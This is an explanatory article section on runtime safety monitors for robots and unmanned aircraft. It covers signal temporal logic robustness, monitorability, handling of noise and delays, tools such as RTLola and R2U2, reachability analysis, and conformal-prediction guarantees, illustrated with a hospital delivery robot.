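### Simulated and real robot arms

The second test used simulated robot arms that stacked blocks, sorted them by colour, or picked up an object and placed it elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two anomaly detectors, logpZO and PCA-kmeans, which measure how much an embedding differs from those in successful runs. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | ETL, threshold with best F1 | ETL, cautious threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
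|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL's average advantage over logpZO is small, and it disappears with the cautious threshold. No method worked well on sorting. ETL's F1 there was 0.593, which would mean, if precision and recall were equal, that it missed about 40% of true cases and about 40% of its detections were false. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar conditions in this task change the embeddings in ambiguous ways.

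The third test used five recorded episodes from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on real robot arms. Each episode had two to four phases, and the monitor had to recognise the current one. The baseline was Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that received a frame and a description of the desired behaviour. ETL's mean F1 was 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen. ETL put the phases in the right order in four of the five episodes, and Qwen in two.

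Five episodes are too few to estimate how reliable the method would be on other tasks. On the only episode with four phases, Qwen scored slightly higher than ETL, with an F1 of 0.585 against 0.531. Qwen2-VL-2B is also a weak baseline. It is a 2024 model with only about two billion parameters, and much stronger models were available when the ETL paper appeared in May 2026. The result is therefore little evidence that embedding distances work better than prompting a current model. ETL also had an advantage because its encoder's training data included DROID.

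A larger test in the paper's appendix had much worse results. Kapoor and colleagues took 25 DROID episodes in which the robot grasps an object and then releases it, and used 15 of them for evaluation, with correct labels derived from the gripper's position. F1 was 0.666 for "holding" and only 0.258 for "released". For "released", recall was 1.000, but precision was 0.162 and agreement with the correct labels was 0.163. These figures are consistent with a monitor that marked almost every frame as "released".

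The paper nevertheless reports that the monitor identified the order of grasp and release correctly in all 15 episodes. This is weak evidence, because a monitor that marks every frame as "released" will find a release after a grasp in any episode where it detects a grasp before the last frame.

The likely cause, according to Kapoor and colleagues, is that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go of it. The two situations differ in what happened earlier, which a single image may not show. A better approach might be to use images only to check "the gripper is open" and "the gripper is holding the object", and use temporal logic to express their order.

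### When the policy and the monitor make the same mistake

These scores all average over many frames or episodes, but the most important frames for safety are those in which the robot's policy is acting on a mistake. If the policy and the monitor use the same perception network, a patient the network misses will be absent from both the policy's input and the trace the monitor checks, so the robot will not slow down and the monitor will not detect the failure.

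When a logic refers to objects, it is easy to overlook the ones the detector missed. An STPL formula that begins "for every person" covers only the people the detector lists, so it is automatically true if the list is empty. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state the assumption needed to rule this out: "Object detector always detects objects."

A separate detector helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose the policy's network misses the person in 100 of 10,000 encounters. A monitor that relies on the same network catches none of these. A second detector might also miss 1% of people overall. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would overlook about one of the 100. But pale gowns and dim corridors are difficult for both detectors, so it might overlook 40. In general,

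P(both miss) = P(policy misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the policy misses)

The monitor's overall accuracy does not determine the last factor. Engineers have to measure it in encounters where the policy's perception failed.

ETL can have the same weakness. A robot may already compute embeddings for its policy, and reusing them for the monitor saves time. But if the encoder gives a corridor with a patient almost the same embedding as an empty one, the policy and the monitor may both fail.

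Checks over time can catch some shared errors. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe a recording in which a car is visible in the camera image but has no laser measurements, so the labels for that frame omit it. The car appears in the labels of the next frame, which violates a requirement that any car driving towards the vehicle was also present one frame earlier. The check works with a single perception system, but only once the car has appeared. If the system misses a patient in every frame, the record is consistent and the check finds no violation.

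A different sensor offers more independence. Seshia and colleagues observe that a property also determines which sensors are needed to check it. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest object without recognising what that object is. The hospital could therefore monitor a stricter rule, that the robot must slow down whenever anything is within 1 m. A robot that obeys this rule also obeys the original one, as long as the scanner detects everyone.

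Under the stricter rule, the robot would have to stay below 0.3 m/s in a corridor with 0.6 m of free space on each side of it, because the walls would always be within 1 m. Engineers could use a map to remove the walls from the scanner's data, but the monitor would then depend on the accuracy of the map and of the robot's estimated position. A tolerance wide enough to cover errors in both might also remove a patient leaning against the wall.

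## How does a monitor judge a run that has not finished?

Even with perfect measurements of distance and speed, a monitor has data only on the part of the delivery that has already happened. When the nurse steps out of the doorway, the robot has 0.5 s to slow down, and until then it may be too early to report success or failure. Engineers can use temporal logic to define exactly what a monitor can report at each moment and how close the robot came to breaking the rule.

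### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

- **Always p** means that p holds now and at every later step.
- **Eventually p** means that p holds now or at some later step.
- **p until q** means that q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that. An example is "the robot stays below 0.3 m/s until the person is more than 1 m away".

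LTL counts steps instead of seconds, and its predicates are simply true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL), as Manganaris and colleagues explain, extends it to measured quantities. Each STL predicate compares a quantity with a threshold, and each temporal operator can have a time window. In STL, the hospital's rule is

always ( d ≤ 1 m implies eventually[0, 0.5 s] v < 0.3 m/s )

Every moment with a person within 1 m therefore starts a duty to get below 0.3 m/s in the next 0.5 s.

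STL also assigns each formula a robustness, the signed margin by which a trace satisfies or violates it. The table gives the usual definition, which *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) also uses. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at time t.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f > 0 | f(t) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
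| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a, b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a, b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | for each s from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, s) and the lowest ρ(φ, r) between t and s; the robustness is the largest of these values |

"Always" takes the smallest margin because the condition must hold at every moment, and "eventually" takes the largest because the condition needs to hold only once. A positive result means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative one means the trace violates it. Deshmukh and colleagues count a result of exactly zero as satisfied, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive.

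"A implies B" means the same as "not A, or B". The robustness of the hospital's rule at one moment t is therefore the larger of d(t) − 1 and the largest value of 0.3 − v(s) over the next 0.5 s. The robustness of the whole rule is the smallest of these values over all moments t.

### One encounter, sample by sample

A monitor that reads an unfinished trace needs three verdicts. It reports "satisfied" if every possible continuation would satisfy the property, "violated" if every possible continuation would violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. Deshmukh and colleagues extend this idea to robustness. Their monitor calculates an interval that contains every value the final robustness could still take. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole interval is positive, "violated" if it is all negative, and "undecided" if it extends to both sides of zero.

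Suppose the delivery robot records a sample every 0.25 s and its speed always lies between 0 and 0.8 m/s. The last two columns of the table cover the first duty, which lasts from 0.25 s to 0.75 s.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | 0.3 − speed (m/s) | Possible final margin (m/s) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.4 | 0.80 | −0.50 | – | no duty yet |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 to 0.30 | undecided |
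| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 to 0.30 | undecided |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | satisfied |

At 0.5 s, the best speed margin so far is −0.20 m/s. The final margin cannot be lower, because "eventually" keeps the largest value, and it could still rise to 0.30 m/s if the robot stopped completely. The last sample fixes the final margin at 0.05 m/s, so the robot meets the duty. The samples at 0.5 s and 0.75 s each start another duty, and the same final speed meets both.

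If the last speed is 0.35 m/s instead, the largest of the three margins is −0.05 m/s, and the robot has violated the duty. One violated duty violates the whole rule, so the duty that started at 0.5 s can no longer change the verdict, even though it is still open.

These margins are all in metres per second, but the full formula also contains d − 1, which is in metres. In the second version of the trace, the robustness at 0.25 s is the larger of −0.1 m and −0.05 m/s, and engineers must scale these values before comparing them. They might divide distances by 1 m and speeds by 0.3 m/s, which gives −0.10 and about −0.17. The robustness is then −0.10, from the distance, whereas the unscaled calculation took it from the speed. Scaling by positive constants never changes whether the robot broke the rule, but it can change which of two violations looks worse. A ranking of near misses by robustness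 therefore depends partly on the engineers' choice of scale.

### What a finite trace can settle

The monitor confirmed after 0.5 s that one duty was met, but it can never report "satisfied" for the whole rule while the robot keeps running. *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) explains why. One moment at which p is false refutes "always p" for good, but no finite trace can confirm it, because p might become false later. A finite trace can confirm "eventually p", since p only has to be true once, but can't refute it, because p might still become true.

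The hospital's speed rule must always hold, with no end time, so after a year without a violation the correct verdict is still "undecided". The requirement "the medicine eventually reaches the ward" has no deadline, so a robot that has been stuck in a lift for three hours has not violated it, because it could still deliver the medicine later. Engineers can avoid both problems by adding limits. If the medicine must reach the ward within 20 minutes, the monitor can report a violation when that time runs out. If the speed rule applies to a single delivery, the monitor can confirm that the robot followed it once the delivery is over and no obligation under the rule is still pending.

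Some properties cannot be confirmed or refuted by any finite trace. For example, "always eventually p", where p means "the robot is at its charger", requires the robot to keep returning to its charger forever. A monitor cannot confirm this from past visits, because the robot might never go back, or refute it from a long absence, because the robot might still return and keep returning.

A property is monitorable if, after every possible finite trace, some finite continuation would lead to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". "Always eventually p" fails this test from the beginning. Other properties fail it only after certain traces. One example is "the robot starts at its charger, or it returns there again and again forever". If the robot starts at the charger, the monitor can report "satisfied" immediately. If it starts anywhere else, no later observation can settle the question, and researchers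 call such a trace "ugly". Havelund and Peled describe how a program can analyse a formula in advance and alert the user when a verdict is no longer possible.

Monitorability is a weak requirement, since a verdict only has to remain possible. The hospital's rule is monitorable because the robot could always break it, but if the robot never does, the monitor will never reach a verdict.

A definite verdict should also be permanent, and the monitor should give it as early as possible. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) calls these two requirements impartiality and anticipation. How early the monitor can give a verdict depends on which continuations of the run it treats as possible. Suppose the robot is travelling at 0.8 m/s with 0.1 s left and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². It can slow only to 0.7 m/s, so a violation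 is physically certain, but a monitor that allows for any speed still reports "undecided". If engineers give the monitor the braking limit as an assumption, it can report the violation earlier. It then needs a fourth verdict for traces that contradict the assumption, and a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" may later change to that one. A verdict based on a forecast of what the robot will probably do may be wrong even if every assumption holds.

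### Memory and computing time

A simple online monitor could store the whole trace and recalculate everything after each sample, but it would become slower and need more memory as the delivery went on. The algorithm by Deshmukh and colleagues stores intermediate results instead. For the hospital's rule, it works roughly as follows:

1. When a sample arrives, calculate its distance and speed margins.
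2. Use the new speed margin to narrow the interval of every duty that is still open, and start a new entry for the current moment.
3. When an entry's time window closes, its interval shrinks to one number. Keep that number only if it is the smallest so far, and delete the entry.

The monitor therefore stores one number for the settled past, plus the open entries. If the longest time window is w and samples are at least Δ apart, there are at most about w/Δ open entries, however long the delivery lasts. That limit is 2 for the trace above, 5 at 10 samples per second and 500 at 1,000. If the hospital needs only a verdict, not a margin, the timer described earlier is enough, because one speed sample below 0.3 m/s meets every open duty and only the oldest deadline matters.

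Deshmukh and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine properties of simulated robots that students had programmed, with about 1,450 to 1,780 runs for each property. For eight properties, recalculating everything took between 45 and 84 times as much computing time as the algorithm. For the ninth, it took only about 13 times as much, and monitoring with the algorithm added roughly a tenth to the simulation time, although the paper describes the overhead as below 1%. Even then, the monitor needed about one second of computing for a run of up to 60 seconds, which would be fast enough for a robot in use.

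Their algorithm also produces numbers for some unbounded formulas. These numbers are easy to misread because the algorithm scores the trace as if it had just ended, so they don't show whether the robot will satisfy the formula in the future. For "always eventually p", the result is the current margin of p. If p means that the robot is at its charger, the result is positive while the robot is there and negative while it is away.

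The memory a monitor needs also depends on how engineers write the property. The hospital's rule refers to what happens after a person comes close. An equivalent version refers only to the past, and forbids any moment at which a person was within 1 m half a second ago and the speed has been at least 0.3 m/s ever since. Havelund and Peled show that a monitor for an LTL formula about the past needs to store only two truth values for each part of the formula. For formulas about the future, the memory can grow exponentially with the formula's length. One of their examples requires the last block of n bits in a trace to match some earlier block, so the monitor has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible blocks (more than a million for n = 20) have occurred.

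Past-time formulas are not always better than future-time ones. Some properties that are short in one form become exponentially long in the other. A monitor that only checks whether the past-time formula holds at the current step can also report a violation several steps after it became unavoidable.

### Gaps, delays and noise

Unlike the four samples in the table, real samples are often inexact or late, and the same intervals can represent the missing information.

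Even a perfect sensor leaves gaps between samples. Deshmukh and colleagues assume that each value stays constant until the next one arrives, which can hide a brief encounter. Suppose two samples taken 0.25 s apart both show a person 1.2 m away, and the distance can change by at most 2 m/s. The person could have come as close as 0.95 m halfway between the samples. A monitor that assumes a constant distance finds no duty, while one that uses the interval of possible distances reports that a duty may have started.

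A lost message has a similar effect. If the speed at 0.75 s never arrives, the first duty's margin stays between −0.20 and 0.30 m/s, and the verdict remains "undecided" even though the deadline has passed. A late message can still settle the verdict if its timestamp shows when the robot took the measurement. If the clocks are imprecise, the measurement time is known only as an interval, as in *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022). A speed of 0.25 m/s, measured at some point between 0.70 and 0.80 s, might have come after the deadline, so it does not prove that the robot met the duty.

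Noise widens the range of possible margins. If the measured final speed is 0.25 m/s with an error of at most 0.02 m/s, the margin lies between 0.03 and 0.07 m/s, and the robot has met the duty. With an error of up to 0.10 m/s, the margin lies between −0.05 and 0.15 m/s, and the monitor cannot decide whether the robot has met the duty.

A monitor can sometimes reach a definite verdict from an uncertain measurement. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) combines predicates using a three-valued logic in which "unknown or false" is unknown, but "unknown or true" is true. If the distance is 1.0 ± 0.2 m, the monitor cannot determine whether a duty has started. But if the robot is already moving at 0.1 m/s, it satisfies the rule whether or not the duty has started.

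Simple interval arithmetic can be far too cautious because it treats errors as independent even when they have the same cause. This is also why it exaggerated the robot's offset in the corridor example. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RLola, a monitoring language that represents each source of error by a symbol and carries the symbols through the calculation. Its main example is a warehouse robot that adds up its movements to estimate its position. Each measured movement has a calibration error of up to 0.9, which is the same every time, and a random error of up to 0.1. If the robot makes five moves forwards and five back, simple intervals give a position error of up to 10. In RLola, the calibration errors cancel, leaving only the random errors, which add up to at most 1.

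The warehouse robot's specification avoids undecided verdicts by requiring an alarm when more than 65% of the range of possible positions lies beyond the boundary. The 65% threshold is a convention, not the probability that the robot has left the safe area.

Finkbeiner and colleagues also built an offline version that searches for a single set of errors that could explain the whole recording without a violation. In one example, the robot could have been inside the boundary at the first point only if the calibration error was positive, and at the fifth only if it was not. No single calibration error meets both conditions, so the robot must have left the safe area at least once, although the online monitor had raised no alarm. However, the offline search had not finished after an hour on a driving recording of about 5,500 events, whereas the online monitor's running time grows linearly with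 the length of the recording.

All these intervals are correct only if the error bounds are, and an allowance of ±0.2 m does not cover a missed person.

### Monitors on aircraft

Much of the practical experience with such monitors comes from unmanned aircraft. RTLola, a real-time language related to RLola, treats each sensor's readings as an input stream. Engineers write equations that calculate output streams from the inputs, and triggers that raise an alarm when a condition holds. For the hospital, an output stream could contain the age of the oldest open duty, and a trigger could raise an alarm when that age reached 0.5 s. Unlike the basic STL operators, the equations can also calculate counts and averages, such as the mean altitude over the last minute.

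Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, developed monitors for superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center. Satellite positioning was a particular concern. When they pushed an aircraft around an enclosed yard by hand, the speed from its GPS receiver was wrong by up to 1.5 m/s. Their monitors therefore raised an alarm in any of these cases:

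- The receiver had sent fewer than 10 updates in 3 s.
- Too few satellites had been in range too often during the last 5 s.
- The GPS position differed by more than 0.5 m from the one calculated from the accelerometer.

Another monitor checked whether the helicopter had crossed the boundary of its permitted area. The monitors ran on a separate configurable chip, so they took no computing time from the flight software. Each of the three specifications needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 W, and the engineers could calculate both figures before take-off.

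RTLola later became part of aircraft development at Volocopter, a German manufacturer. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. One checked that the remote-control system switched to its backup within 200 ms of losing the main connection. Another identified the current phase of flight. Because the sensors sent readings at different rates, this monitor compared how often each condition had held during the last second. Not every monitor reached a test flight, but in one flight the monitor sent its results to the ground station for the remote pilot. The study is mainly about fitting monitors into development and does not establish how often they would catch real faults. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) reports further flight tests, including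 some in which RTLola monitors safeguarded machine-learning components.

R2U2 is a monitoring tool first designed for NASA's Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft with a wingspan of 13 feet. It uses a version of LTL with time limits. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give one of its flight rules, which has the same form as the hospital's:

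always ( take-off command implies eventually[0, 40 s] altitude ≥ 600 ft )

Other rules compared sensors with one another or checked that values stayed within limits. Engineers have since used R2U2 with Robonaut2, NASA's humanoid robot, and for the Lunar Gateway space station.

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, applied R2U2 to a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. One of their formulas is meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts too long:

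always ( error > 10° until[0, 9 s] error ≤ 8° )

The formula as written is stricter than that. Even a brief error of 9° violates it, because the part before "until" is then false and the part after it is not yet true. "Always (error > 10° implies eventually[0, 9 s] error ≤ 8°)" matches the stated purpose better. A monitor would evaluate either formula correctly, so engineers have to find such mistakes by testing the formula on traces whose correct verdict they already know.

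## Can a monitor warn before a violation happens?

A monitor with the right formula and accurate data can still report a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the robot must never touch a person. A monitor that only checks the trace reports a violation at the moment of contact or, if it is given the braking limit, once contact is unavoidable.

A useful warning has to come while the robot can still avoid the person. Braking at 1 m/s² from 0.8 m/s, the robot needs 0.8 s and 0.32 m to stop. If the monitor and brakes take 0.2 s to respond, the robot travels another 0.16 m. A visitor walking towards it at 1.2 m/s covers 1.2 m in the full 1 s, so the warning must come when the two are still about 1.7 m apart.

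A monitor can look that far ahead in two main ways. It can calculate everything the robot could do next, or it can forecast what the robot will probably do and allow for errors in the forecast.

### Recalculating reachable sets during the run

Reachability analysis, which encloses every state the robot could reach, is in some ways easier during a run than at design time. It can start from the robot's current state instead of every permitted start state, look only a few seconds ahead, and use the obstacles the sensors have found. But it must finish before its answer is out of date. Yel, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Assured runtime monitoring and planning* that the method was hard to use for run-time monitoring because it took so much computation.

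Tools have since become much faster. *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents a tool that encloses the network's commands and the robot's motion in polynomials with error margins. On a cruise-control benchmark with six state variables and a network of 60 neurons, the tool took less than 3 s, compared with 1,980 s for an earlier tool, Verisig 2.0.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried POLAR-Express on a moving robot in a ROS2 simulator. The robot was a Turtlebot, a small wheeled machine with a laser scanner and a top speed of 0.22 m/s. A network with two layers of 64 neurons steered it through a left turn, using only its position and heading. The researchers had trained the network on 100 demonstrations without obstacles, then placed obstacles on its route. Every 0.2 s, the software did the following:

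1. It estimated the robot's position and located obstacles from the laser scan.
2. It calculated the set of states that the robot could reach under the network's control over the next 10 steps.
3. If that set overlapped an obstacle, a simpler controller took over and steered around it.
4. It kept checking the network while the simpler controller drove, and gave control back once the set was clear.

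On a laptop, calculating 10 steps ahead took less than 0.2 s on average if the polynomials were of degree 3 or lower. Calculating 15 steps ahead took 0.26 s, which was too slow. Longer horizons also made the robot more cautious, partly because over-approximation error builds up with each step. When the horizon rose from 10 to 30 steps, the robot's time under the simpler controller rose from 21 s to 29 s, and the whole run lengthened from about 78 s to 89 s.

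These timings are averages, but a safety check must meet its deadline every time. Yang and colleagues also treated the estimated position as exact and assumed that the simpler controller was always safe. They showed only example routes with stationary obstacles and did not report a collision rate.

Moving people are a harder problem. Suppose a visitor is 3 m from the delivery robot and can walk at up to 1.5 m/s in any direction. After one second the visitor could be 1.5 m closer and the robot 0.8 m closer, which leaves a gap of 0.7 m. A monitor that allows for this worst case would raise an alarm for almost everyone in a corridor, although few visitors walk straight at a robot.

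Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computing time:

- Vanderbilt University's *Runtime (Online) Verification of Autonomous Systems with Real-Time Reachability* (2021) describes leaving the network unanalysed and observing only its effect on the physical system.
- *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that reachability analysis may need more memory and processing than a real-time system has. For its rover, it instead used a fixed safety envelope, which can limit speed, position and distance from obstacles.
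- *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) does the expensive analysis in advance and trains a network to reproduce the results, which the robot can then query quickly. The network does not automatically inherit the guarantees of the exact solution.
- *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) runs the calculation in parallel and uses the reachable sets to choose the robot's actions, including on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. It still describes reachability analysis for network-controlled systems as largely offline.

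### Forecasting the rest of the run

The second approach uses a forecast instead of the worst case. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and predicts how it continues. The method works with any predictor because it measures how much too optimistic the predictions were on earlier runs, then allows for errors of that size.

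The hospital could apply it to the following rule: for 2 s after a person comes within 3 m, the robot must stay at least 0.5 m away from them. The robustness is the smallest distance during those 2 s, minus 0.5 m. What Lindemann and colleagues call the direct method then has five steps:

1. Train the predictor on one set of runs, and hold back K other runs for calibration.
2. For each calibration run, give the predictor only the data available when the person came within 3 m. Calculate the robustness ρ̂ of the run it predicts.
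3. Calculate the true robustness ρ from what happened next, and record the error R = ρ̂ − ρ. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Choose an error level δ and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Let C be the p-th smallest, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
5. In a new run, certify that the robot will follow the rule only if ρ̂ > C.

This is conformal prediction, and it works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 errors. The probability that it is one of the p smallest is therefore at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is, R ≤ C, so

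ρ = ρ̂ − R ≥ ρ̂ − C

If ρ̂ is greater than C, the true robustness must be positive. This argument does not require the errors to follow any particular distribution.

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration runs and chooses an error level of 5%. Then p = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.12 m, the monitor subtracts 0.12 m from every prediction:

- **Predicted robustness of 0.20 m.** The lower bound is 0.08 m, so the monitor certifies the run.
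- **Predicted robustness of 0.10 m.** The lower bound is −0.02 m, so the monitor does not certify it.

In the second result, the robot's predicted distance is still 0.6 m, so the result is not a forecast of failure. If the robot slows down after every such result, it will often slow down unnecessarily.

Lower error levels need more calibration runs. With too few, no calibration error is large enough to serve as the bound, and the monitor can never certify anything. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum as K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, where K is the number of runs and δ is the error level. An error level of 5% needs at least 19 runs, and 0.1% needs at least 999.

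### Bounding each predicted state

The indirect method in the 2023 paper bounds the error in every predicted state, so unlike the direct method, it shows which part of a rule is at risk and when. For each future step, it finds a radius around the predicted state that should contain the true state. It then calculates the lowest robustness that any states within those radii could produce, and certifies the run if that value is positive.

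All the radii must be correct at once, so the indirect method divides the error level among the steps. At ten samples per second, the hospital's 2 s forecast has 20 steps, so each gets 0.05/20 = 0.25%. This requires at least 399 calibration runs, so with 99 the method could not certify anything. It is also more conservative, because it allows for the worst error at every step at once.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scales each step's error by a typical large error for that step, then keeps only the largest scaled error from each run. Each run again provides one number to rank, so the error level does not have to be divided, and 99 runs are enough for an error level of 5%.

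### Tests on simulated aircraft and cars

Lindemann and colleagues tested their methods in simulation with an error level of 5%, first on an F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 m for the next 2 s during a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. They used 1,520 runs to train the predictor, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. In the direct method, the bound on the forecast error held in 96 of the 100 test runs. No certified run broke the altitude rule under either method, but the indirect method gave lower, more cautious estimates.

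The other system was a car in the CARLA driving simulator, which had to stay in its lane through a 180-degree left turn. Two learned controllers drove it. One imitated expert driving, and the other used a barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. Each controller had 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The first rule limited the car's distance from the centre of the lane to 2.25. The second applied whenever that distance reached 1.25 or more, and required the car to get closer than 1.25 within 5 s and then stay closer for 5 s.

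| Controller and rule | Test runs in which the error bound held | Certified runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, distance limit | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Imitation, recovery | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Barrier function, distance limit | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Barrier function, recovery | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The 92 is below the target of 95, but with this many runs, chance could easily account for the difference. Lindemann and colleagues did not use the indirect method on the car. With 200 calibration runs, that method could have covered at most 10 future steps at this error level.

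The last column shows that the monitor rarely certified a run that then failed. A monitor that never certified anything would have zeros throughout this column, so the column does not show how useful the monitor was. Assessing it as a warning system would also require knowing how many safe runs it failed to certify and how long before each violation it warned.

### What the 95% refers to

The proof in the 2023 paper shows that the probability that the monitor certifies a run and the run then breaks the rule is at most 5%. It does not show that a certified run will follow the rule with a probability of at least 95%, although the theorem is easy to read that way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 encounters have a forecast error above C. If the monitor certifies 900 encounters, at most 50 of those, or about 6%, can break the rule. If it certifies only 100, as many as half of them could.

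The 5% is also an average over different kinds of encounter. Suppose 90% of encounters happen by day and 10% at night. If the forecast error exceeds C in 1% of the daytime encounters and 41% of the night ones, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. The guarantee holds overall, but it doesn't limit the risk to 5% for this run in this corridor. The hospital could calibrate separately for the night if it had enough night runs.

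The calibration runs are a random sample, and the guarantee averages over them too. A hospital that happened to record 99 easy encounters would get a value of C that is too small. If the errors vary continuously, the true coverage for one calibration set follows a beta distribution, according to the survey by Lindemann and colleagues. With 99 runs and a 5% error level, coverage averages 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 runs, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points.

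A hospital with only one calibration set may want more certainty about that set. The survey describes a variant in which, with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of calibration runs, coverage is at least 1 − δ. One version replaces 1 − δ in the calculation of the rank by

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β) / 2K)

With 1,000 runs and both δ and β at 5%, the monitor uses the 990th smallest error instead of the 951st. With 99 runs, this version gives no finite bound.

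All these results require exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs, including the new one, would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments of one run generally are not, because a robot that is too close to a person now will probably still be too close 0.1 s later. An encounter with 600 samples therefore counts as only one calibration run.

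For the same reason, the guarantee above covers only one forecast per run, made at a point fixed in advance. A monitor that makes a new forecast every 0.1 s has many more chances to be wrong. To cover every forecast in a run, engineers can take the largest error from each calibration run and rank those maximum errors.

The monitor by Hoxha and colleagues, which judges the recent past from images, confirmed a true condition much less often under this stronger guarantee. They tested it on a simulated robot at a pedestrian crossing, with an error level of 10%. One condition required enough clear space ahead over the last few steps, and the test data always met it. The monitor confirmed this condition 97% of the time when the guarantee covered one randomly chosen moment per run, but only 50% of the time when it covered every moment and the allowance for error was about 15 times larger.

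Their method bounds the errors in a fixed list of basic conditions, so one calibration covers every rule that combines those conditions with "and" and "or". With the direct method, the hospital can keep its predictor when a rule changes, but it has to recalculate the calibration errors.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the hospital calibrates its monitor on an adult ward, then moves the robot to a children's ward. Children change direction more suddenly, so the forecast might be too optimistic by more than 0.12 m in 20% of encounters. The monitor would still subtract 0.12 m and report the same 5% error level. Updating the robot's policy could have a similar effect. The monitor's own alarms could too, because they change how the runs continue.

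Zhao and colleagues extended the method to shifts of limited size. One of their measures of shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. Suppose this distance is at most ε. If the forecast error exceeds some bound in 3% of runs under the old conditions and ε is 0.02, it exceeds that bound in at most 5% under the new ones. The monitor therefore has to use a stricter error level of δ − ε on the old data, which changes the rank to

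p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

The table applies this to the hospital's 99 runs, with invented values for the larger errors.

| Assumed shift ε | Error used as the bound | Size of the bound | Prediction of 0.20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest | 0.12 m | certified |
| 0.02 | 97th smallest | 0.17 m | certified |
| 0.04 | 99th smallest | 0.31 m | not certified |
| 0.05 or more | none | infinite | never certified |

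Once the assumed shift is as large as the error level, no amount of calibration data gives a finite bound, because the new conditions could include a kind of encounter that makes up 5% of runs but never occurred in the old data.

This limit matters because even small physical changes can produce large values of ε. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the standard deviation of the random noise in an aircraft's altitude rose from 3 feet to 3.5, and they used an ε of 0.142, nearly three times the hospital's error level. In another, a swarm of five simulated drones flew among obstacles at a reference speed of 5.9 instead of 6. The estimated shift was 0.172, so they set the error level at 20%, which may be too high for a rule about touching patients.

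At that level, the correction worked as intended. In 50 repeats of the aircraft test with new samples, the direct method reached the required coverage of 80% only with the correction. The indirect methods reached it without a correction because they were already cautious enough. The uncorrected direct method fell short again for a rule that required one drone to avoid obstacles, reach its goal and stay in contact with an observer on the ground.

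Zhao and colleagues also compared three predictors on the drones, with a required coverage of 70%. The least accurate, a transformer network, had a coverage of 87%, compared with 78% for an LSTM, because its bounds were much wider. Such wide bounds gave little information about how well each run would go. A poor predictor therefore need not invalidate the guarantee, but the monitor can certify fewer runs with it.

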